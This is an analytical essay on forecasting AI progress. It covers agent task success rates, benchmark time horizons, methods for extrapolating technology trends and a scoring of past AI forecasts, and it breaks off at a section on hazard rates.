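OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

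OpenAI warns that part of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in which tasks its staff choose to give agents. The rate will go up as researchers learn what agents are good at and down as they try more ambitious tasks. The amount of agent work has grown much faster than the success rate. In October the typical researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday in May.

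Naam argues from these figures that forecasts based on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that the longest real tasks models complete with 80% success take a human about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that this gap is growing.

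METR's data support Naam on the size of the gap between benchmarks and real research. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The critic Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that none of the models in that paper passed 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. METR also found that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that had passed a widely used coding test. By METR's estimates, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, so a 33-fold gap is plausible.

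If the gap between the benchmark and real work stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by less than two years at one doubling every 4.3 months. A widening gap would be more serious, because nobody could then estimate performance on real work by assuming a fixed delay. METR found that time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from different starting levels, which suggests a steady gap.

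OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the two bands of tasks stand for lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates in each month gives these time horizons for OpenAI's real tasks:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

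At 50% success, performance on real work improved nearly as fast as on the benchmark, but at 80% it hardly improved, as Naam argues. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the two bands used to calculate them, though the October figure matches Naam's.

The two rows differ because task length mattered less in October than in March. Agents now fail some tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or faulty tools. Suppose an agent would fail 15% of tasks however short they were. To reach 50% overall, it would need to succeed at 59% of the others, but to reach 80% it would need 94%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for such failures, so they don't explain the whole gap. But they make any 80% time horizon very sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

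METR's benchmark may show the same split. One commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 50% and 80% measures used to rise together but have recently diverged. Another suspects that the newest 50% scores are noisy. The similar pattern in OpenAI's data suggests that the split may be partly real, and that AI's ability to do longer tasks is improving faster than its reliability.

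### The present rate

OpenAI's index also suggests a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the ECI. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, well below 90%. The two versions may not be strictly comparable, and the periods overlap, which would hide part of any recent change. Anthropic may also have sped up more because it started from a slower pace.

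Perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on checkable tasks, also points to faster progress. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI published its models' scores in November, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. Scores then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Pre-training at OpenAI had therefore plateaued for most of the period in which the ECI was rising, and it has now started to add to the gains from reasoning. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

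AI seems to be improving faster on well-specified tasks than it was in 2025, probably by a factor of 1.2 to 2 across the leading companies. This speedup comes on top of a larger one in 2024. Anthropic is the strongest case for the upper end, but most of the evidence isn't public. Nobody can yet say whether progress has sped up on messier work, because OpenAI's record of real tasks begins only in January 2026 and there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

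## When does extending a trend work, and when does it fail?

A measured rate of progress helps a forecaster only if it lasts, and AI's recent rates are too new for us to know whether they will. But many older products have decades of cost records, which researchers have used to test how well extending the trend would have predicted later costs.

### How well cost trends have held

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They modelled each as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks last, so after a bad year the cost doesn't return to its old trend line. A forecast starts from the latest cost and extends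 it at the average past rate.

They then put themselves in the past. Starting from each year in a record, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the years that followed, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. If the model is right, the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ comes from future shocks, and no amount of history reduces it. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that repeats every year, and more history does reduce that.

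For solar panels, K is 0.15, which gives the typical errors below. A factor of 2 means the real cost could easily be twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| 17 | 3.66 | 2.14 |

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the logarithm of the price had been falling by about 0.10 a year for 33 years. At that rate it should fall by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030, which gives a forecast price of $0.15. The formula gives a typical error in the logarithm of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. The 2030 price would be above the 2013 price only if the logarithm ended up more than 1.7 above its forecast, and the chance of that is a little over 1%.

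The real chance is higher, because the squared errors in the test were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical error to about 1.03 and the chance of a higher price to the 5% that Farmer and Lafond report. The 95% range for 2030 is then very wide, from about 2 cents to $1.13, but nearly all of it lies below the 2013 price.

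Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved steadily as the number of past changes they used rose from 4 to 16, so old data were still informative and most rates of progress must have been fairly stable. Their records contained several clear breaks, but not enough to ruin the forecasts. More than about 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although they had less data at that range.

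These results are better than a real forecaster would have achieved, because Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies using each complete record, which nobody could have seen at the time. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, which showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The test therefore shows that an established fall in cost usually continues, but it can't measure how often a plateau ends, because it leaves out the technologies that stayed on a plateau throughout.

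### Tying cost to production

Wright's law, which dates to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles, the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated that the cost of solar panels is proportional to cumulative production to the power −0.38, which means it falls by about 23% with each doubling.

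Lafond and colleagues compared the time trend with Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies. The errors were nearly identical, and when the time trend was too optimistic, Wright's law usually was too. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but the test used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

Forecasts of cost based on time and on cumulative production agree because cumulative production usually grows at a steady percentage rate. A running total smooths out the booms and slumps in yearly output. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Log cost falls by 0.38 for each unit rise in log cumulative production, so the predicted fall is 0.121 a year, the same as in the cost record.

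Wright's law is useful when someone plans to change production. If a government doubled the growth rate of solar production, Wright's law would predict costs falling by 21% a year instead of 11%, while a time trend would still predict 11%. The Wright's law forecast is right only if making more panels causes costs to fall. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War in which stimulating demand did push prices down. Even there, a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law did.

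### Which stretch of the past to extend

Farmer and Lafond's result supports using as much history as possible, but old data bias the estimate after the rate of change shifts. Suppose a technology as noisy as solar panels had been falling in cost by 10% a year and then starts falling by 20%. Five years later, averaging the last 30 years should give a rate of 11.7%, while averaging only the last five should give about 20%, but with much more noise. Counting both bias and noise, the typical error in the estimated rate is 8.8 percentage points for the long window and 6.7 for the short one. If the new rate were 15%, the long window would be more accurate, with an error of 5.0 points against 6.7. A short window is more accurate only if the change is large compared with the noise.

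AI time horizons, the task lengths that METR measures, show how much this choice affects a forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times from overlapping stretches of data. The forecasts below start from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | One year on | Two years on |
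|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years the highest forecast is 22 times the lowest. The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as dates. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI will be doing a month of software work by the end of 2029 if the trend since 2019 continues, and by the end of 2027 if the faster recent trend does.

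In January 2026 a METR researcher relied mostly on the long trend, raised the result a little in case the recent pace was real, and forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 12 hours would have taken 229 days at the slowest of the three rates and 104 at the fastest, but it took about 75. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5.

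### Limits that a forecaster can calculate

Trends also fail when they reach a limit, which is sometimes easy to work out beforehand. Farmer and Lafond point out that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and that coal costs about what it did in 1890 after inflation. Even if everything except the fuel became free, the electricity would get only 60% cheaper. Burning the coal twice as efficiently would be a spectacular achievement, but solar panels make an equal gain in about seven and a half years. A forecaster who extended the decline in the cost of building coal plants, which lasted until about 1980, would have missed this limit on the total cost.

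If the limit isn't known, a forecaster can try to estimate it by fitting an S-curve to the data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists S-curves as one of the three main families of curves in use, along with exponential trends and experience curves such as Wright's law. Fitting an S-curve is risky when the data come only from its steep part, as the AI data did in early 2026.

### Metrics that sit near zero

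Extending a trend through a row of zeros gives a forecast of zero, even if the technology is close to a threshold. Erdil therefore limits extrapolation to tasks that AI can already do to some minimal level, where it is often the more reliable method. For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil prefers to reason from how hard they are and what resources they need.

Erdil gives examples of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the AI of the day. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at jobs that programmers could write rules for, shortly before neural networks learned many jobs that nobody could write rules for. Some economists then described AI as cheap prediction, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write and draw. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics.

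Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% in ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and automating them would be worth the cost in 23% of cases, so AI would automate 4.6% of the economy. Cutting costs there by 15% raises output by about 0.8%. The weak point is the 20%, because it reflects only what AI could do at the time. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks, the estimate would rise to 2.4%, and new abilities could also change the other numbers.

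Erdil chose these failures to make a point, and many tasks that score zero today will probably still score zero in five years. Forecasters can look for a finer measure, such as success on each step of a task, and extend its trend instead.

A trend can also continue as predicted without showing what a model will be able to do. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But nobody could have worked out from a model's perplexity how well it would play chess without training the model and seeing.

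### Calling the top too early

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models and estimated that its inflection point, where growth in hours per month begins to slow, was on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential.

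That comparison is weaker than it looks, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from two seconds to four the same weight as a doubling from two hours to four. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues judged it on the same data they fitted it to. They described continued exponential growth as plausible and said their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts were.

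METR says it doesn't fit sigmoids because their early part is almost exactly exponential, so it contains very little information about the ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 hours has nearly the same early part as one with a ceiling of 100 hours and a midpoint one doubling time earlier. Even at its midpoint, a sigmoid is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed, which is about the error in a single time-horizon measurement.

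The forecast failed almost at once. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models in mid-2025 had time horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, so the implied ceiling was roughly three to four hours. Opus 4.6 came out the same month with a time horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its range was above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten puts this forecast first in a list of trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. METR had already published a figure of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December, but that model was not among the 15. Including it might not have changed much, because its range was so wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

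Ge and colleagues also built a model in which an AI's ability is the product of two sigmoids. One represents the basic language model and has its inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning and has its inflection point in June 2026. They proved that a product of several sigmoids that take off one after another can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, AI needs a steady supply of breakthroughs to stay on trend, so a forecast of continued growth assumes that they will keep coming.

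Opus 4.6 was not a test of this model, because the model's forecasts were close to METR's until about July 2026. METR's tasks had saturated by then, but broader indices were still rising in the autumn, with no sign of the plateau the model predicted. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, nevertheless changed the title from a question to the flat statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

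Astral Codex Ten's other examples are official forecasts. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and successive energy outlooks forecast that solar installation would stop accelerating, but it grew again. Extending a trend can fail just as badly. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar power could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued, and its share is still far below that. They had warned that production strays from its exponential trend more often than cost does.

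### Guessing a trend's life from its age

Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, because they are unlikely to come across it at the very end of its life. For example, a geyser that last erupted 10 minutes ago may well erupt within the hour, while one that has been quiet for 100,000 years almost certainly won't.

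If every point in a trend's life is equally likely to be the moment someone looks at it, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress had lasted seven years in 2026, so it had a 2/9 or 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more. Seven years is the median remaining life, but the average is infinite because the formula includes a small chance of extremely long lives.

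The rule is weak because its estimate depends on when someone decides the trend began. If AI's trend began with the first GPT model in 2018, the rule gives a 20% chance that it will end within two years. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started in 2024, the chance is 50%. The rule also assumes that people look at a trend at a random moment, but they tend to ask how long it will last when something dramatic is happening. And it doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when the trend ends.

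In August 2026 the matrix multiplication exponent had been nearly flat for 36 years, so the rule gave it about a 3% chance of changing course within a year. It did so within two months. One unlikely event doesn't refute the rule, but a plateau's age couldn't show that a new method was coming. Astral Codex Ten agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule. An engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out their top speed without knowing the trend's age.

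### Forecasting after a break

Economists have studied broken trends for decades because recessions repeatedly disrupt the trends they forecast. Leaving something out of a model usually does limited harm as long as the world stays the same. Large failures occur when the average level or growth rate of a series shifts but the model's forecasts keep returning to the old one, so the errors all go in the same direction. Restarting each forecast from the latest observation prevents this, but makes forecasts noisier when nothing has changed.

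Farmer and Lafond's random walk restarts this way, and on average it forecast costs better than a fitted line. But it can badly misjudge the rate after a surge. In the earlier example, a metric gains two units a year for decades and then leaps from 600 to 800. Five years later it will be at 810 if it returned to its old rate after the jump, or at 850 if the rate has risen to ten units a year.

| Method | Forecast for five years later |
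|---|---|
| Extend the old line, ignoring the leap | 612 |
| Start at 800, use the average of the last 5 changes | 1,008 |
| Start at 800, use half of that average | 904 |
| Start at 800, use the average of the last 33 changes | 840 |

Averaging only five yearly changes adds a fifth of the leap to the growth forecast for every future year. It is better to forecast from the new level immediately but be slow to change the estimated growth rate.

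Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) give similar advice in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, based on a contest with 100,000 data series, mostly economic and financial. They recommend damping trends, averaging the forecasts of several reasonable methods (including at least one that adapts quickly to breaks), and updating estimates as data arrive, above all after a forecast has failed. One of their simplest methods starts from the latest value, adds half the average past change for each period ahead, and makes a small correction for the latest surprise.

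Halving the trend is probably too much for technology costs. It would raise the 2030 forecast for solar panels from $0.15 to $0.35, yet Farmer and Lafond found that trend forecasts were not significantly too optimistic up to 11 years ahead. The contest's yearly forecasts went only six years ahead, and few of its series resemble the cost of a fast-improving product. A gentler approach makes each year's gain, say, 90% of the previous year's. That barely changes a forecast for next year, but it limits the total gain to ten years' worth of the original trend.

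### What would justify each choice

| Choice | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Extend the long-run rate | Adding older data makes past forecasts more accurate, and nobody has changed the underlying method |
| Extend the recent rate | It predicts data held back from the fit better than the old rate does, the change is large compared with the noise, and it has a known cause |
| Accept a new level but keep the old rate | Several points since the leap run parallel to the old line |
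| Damp the trend | The forecast reaches far ahead compared with the length of the record, or progress depends on an input that can't keep growing, such as spending |
| Fit a ceiling | Someone can calculate the limit independently, or many points fall clearly below the exponential |
| Use something other than the trend | The metric is stuck near zero or has saturated |

For AI, the recent rate has the strongest support for forecasts of the next year or two. Epoch AI's tests on held-back data favoured a rate change in 2024, and reasoning models are a plausible cause. The case for damping is stronger in longer forecasts, because the faster rate has only a short record. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much beyond the point where AI can do a month of work. Its forecasts could then be too low if AI speeds up its own development, or too high if growth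 in computing power slows around 2030.

If the evidence doesn't settle which stretch of data to use, Castle and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts. The geometric mean of the three one-year forecasts made from METR's doubling times is about 40 hours for late 2026, which is twice the lowest forecast and less than half the highest. Nobody can check that figure against METR's current tasks, because it is well beyond the range those tasks can reliably measure.

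## How well did forecasters foresee recent AI progress?

In 2025, AI forecasters had to choose between an old rate of progress and a faster new one, and many gave numbers and dates. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

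Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too.

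| Question | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | – | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
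| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low. The outcomes for his other three forecasts fell within his stated ranges, though he may have been too optimistic in expecting $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

### How big were the misses?

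The FrontierMath miss is probably smaller than it looks. LEAP originally asked for the best score by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not by the end of 2026. Todd's 32% may come from a later question, but if it was his answer for 1 January 2026, he was about nine points too low rather than 62. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 2030 forecasts. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then, and models passed that level four years early.

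Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the exam also changed, when a June update fixed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier then rose from about 35% to 72.5%, with no change to the model. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% therefore came from these corrections, which no forecaster could have extrapolated. Under its rules, LEAP will settle the question on the original problems. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, no model could score above 58% on those, and the experts' forecast of 75% would be judged too high.

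LiveCodeBench Pro has a different weakness, which is its small number of hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published this, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A comment under the page points out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which the best earlier models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's 53% would be eight out of 15. Luck alone can easily move a score by 12 points on a test this short, and the forecasting question counts the best result on a set of problems that keeps changing. The experts' forecasts were too low, but GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 figure five years early by solving only four more problems than the best earlier models.

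### The old trend and the halfway forecast

The time horizon forecasts are easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies one doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had measured since 2019. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast. METR published its 3.1-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

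For later years, the experts expected slower growth than either trend implied. Their median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2030. Even doubling every seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

Todd's own earlier forecasts were too slow for another reason. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower earlier trend. Over two years, the time horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 48-fold if it doubles every 4.3 months. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 23-fold, about half the growth under the faster trend. Forecasting the midpoint was still reasonable, in line with Castle and colleagues' advice on averaging, and would have limited his error if progress had slowed.

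### Gains from a low base

Todd also says he misread small numbers. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Doubling can't continue up to 100%, so the more careful version of the rule uses odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The top FrontierMath score was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. Extending those two points in each way gives quite different forecasts:

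| Date | Same gain in points each month | Same growth in odds each month | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 34% | 77% | 41% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 98% | 94% |

Measuring progress in points worked better for the first date and measuring it in odds worked better for the second, though the corrected exam makes the second result look better than it was. With so few data points, switching to odds would have turned an underestimate for 2025 into a large overestimate.

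One group's forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on three of the four other tests, but 20 points too low on the fourth, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

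Even this group expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI puts the true one at about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they expected to the true figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected, 4.8-fold in a year.

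### Contest problems and research problems

Forecasters' largest miss was on mathematical research. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize level. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium problems in 2000, and people had solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years before the median date, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

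The 2054 date may not be any respondent's own answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents in this series give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, making several judgement calls along the way. Those choices are unlikely to account for a 28-year gap. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers' median date for human-level AI had already moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It's an open question whether they were learning from events or following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

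LEAP's panel was only slightly closer. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People had solved one of the problems in 25 years, and that pace alone would give about a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 are therefore about what we would expect if AI made no difference to the pace. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027.

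The sceptics mainly argued that contest problems and research problems differ in kind. One mathematician on the panel wrote that gifted teenagers can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd also expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new insights. The sceptics were right that most open problems were beyond the models, which still fail at more than nine in ten of them. But the question required a solution to only one of six famous problems, and the average failure rate is weak evidence of whether that would happen.

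The optimists mostly relied on the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". A different company announced a solution 20 months later, which fits Todd's rule about such promises quite well.

Some forecasts were low partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which several panellists thought nearly ruled out the early dates. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median forecast of December 2035.

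AI's performance at the Olympiad also surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

### Biological Anchors and AI 2027

Longer-range forecasts can get the causes of progress right and the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report known as Biological Anchors, which forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra guessed how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain among other yardsticks, and worked out how fast developers were gaining computation. She counted better algorithms as extra computation, since they get more out of each operation. Her median date was 2053.

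Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's Bio Anchors report with foreseeing that progress would come from ever larger training runs, and with getting the growth in spending roughly right. The report's big error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when later measurements found about 200%. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year with the lower figure and 10.8-fold with the higher one. A trillion-fold gap would take about 18 years to close at the first rate and under 12 at the second.

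Cotra had written that she had researched this part of the model least. Her main source measured how much the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell over seven years, which implied efficiency gains of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Later work found the opposite pattern, with slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and faster progress at the frontier.

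Astral Codex Ten considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but LEAP's experts disagree. In spring 2026 they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, their even-odds date falls in the late 2050s, a little later than Cotra's. Their record on nearer-term questions is a reason to discount this forecast, and they made it before the autumn's mathematical results.

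*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI automating its own research and improving explosively within a few years. Todd cites an estimate from the project's own blog that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which puts the world two to five months behind after 18 months. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The team presented the scenario as its single most likely path, but expected the median outcome to take longer because its forecast had a long tail of later dates.

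*AI 2027* was less accurate outside technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that *AI 2027* predicted China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) has a similar record. It correctly predicted chatbots, written-out reasoning and AI agents, but it also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines.

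### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts about work have tended to err in the other direction, by predicting too much change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, and that there is still a shortage. This shows that the career advice was wrong, though not whether software reads scans better than people do.

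The same site has settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it tracks, and the only one that came true was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Besides Hinton's, the failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. These results look much worse for company leaders than Todd's assessment, partly because the site counts any prediction that misses its deadline as a failure, while Todd gives some credit to one that comes true a year late.

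Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress in other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

### Were the scored questions a fair sample?

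Scoring long-range forecasts before their deadlines biases the results towards finding that forecasters were too slow. If someone says that AI will probably solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a solution in 2026 would show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2040. Several of Todd's most striking misses are of this kind. Collections of famous predictions have the opposite bias, because people attract attention by promising dramatic things soon. The fairest test is a set of questions with one fixed date that has passed, such as Epoch AI's for the end of 2025. The results there were milder. Forecasts were about right for benchmark scores, far too low for revenue and too high for public concern about AI.

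Todd's questions also overlap. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose with the same advance in reasoning models, on tasks a computer can mark. A forecaster who underestimated that advance would miss all three, so the three misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than three independent errors would be. Todd and most of the panel were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

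The 2022 tournament covered a wider range of subjects, though only 38 of its 172 questions have an answer so far. On those 38, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the extended trend. The people who did best on these short-run questions did not share a particular view of the long-run risks.

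## How can a forecast allow for a surge that has not begun?

A forecast that only extends a trend assigns no probability to a surge. A forecaster can correct this by adding a hazard rate to the trend, even without knowing when the surge will begin or what will cause it. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet.

### A trend with a chance of a jump

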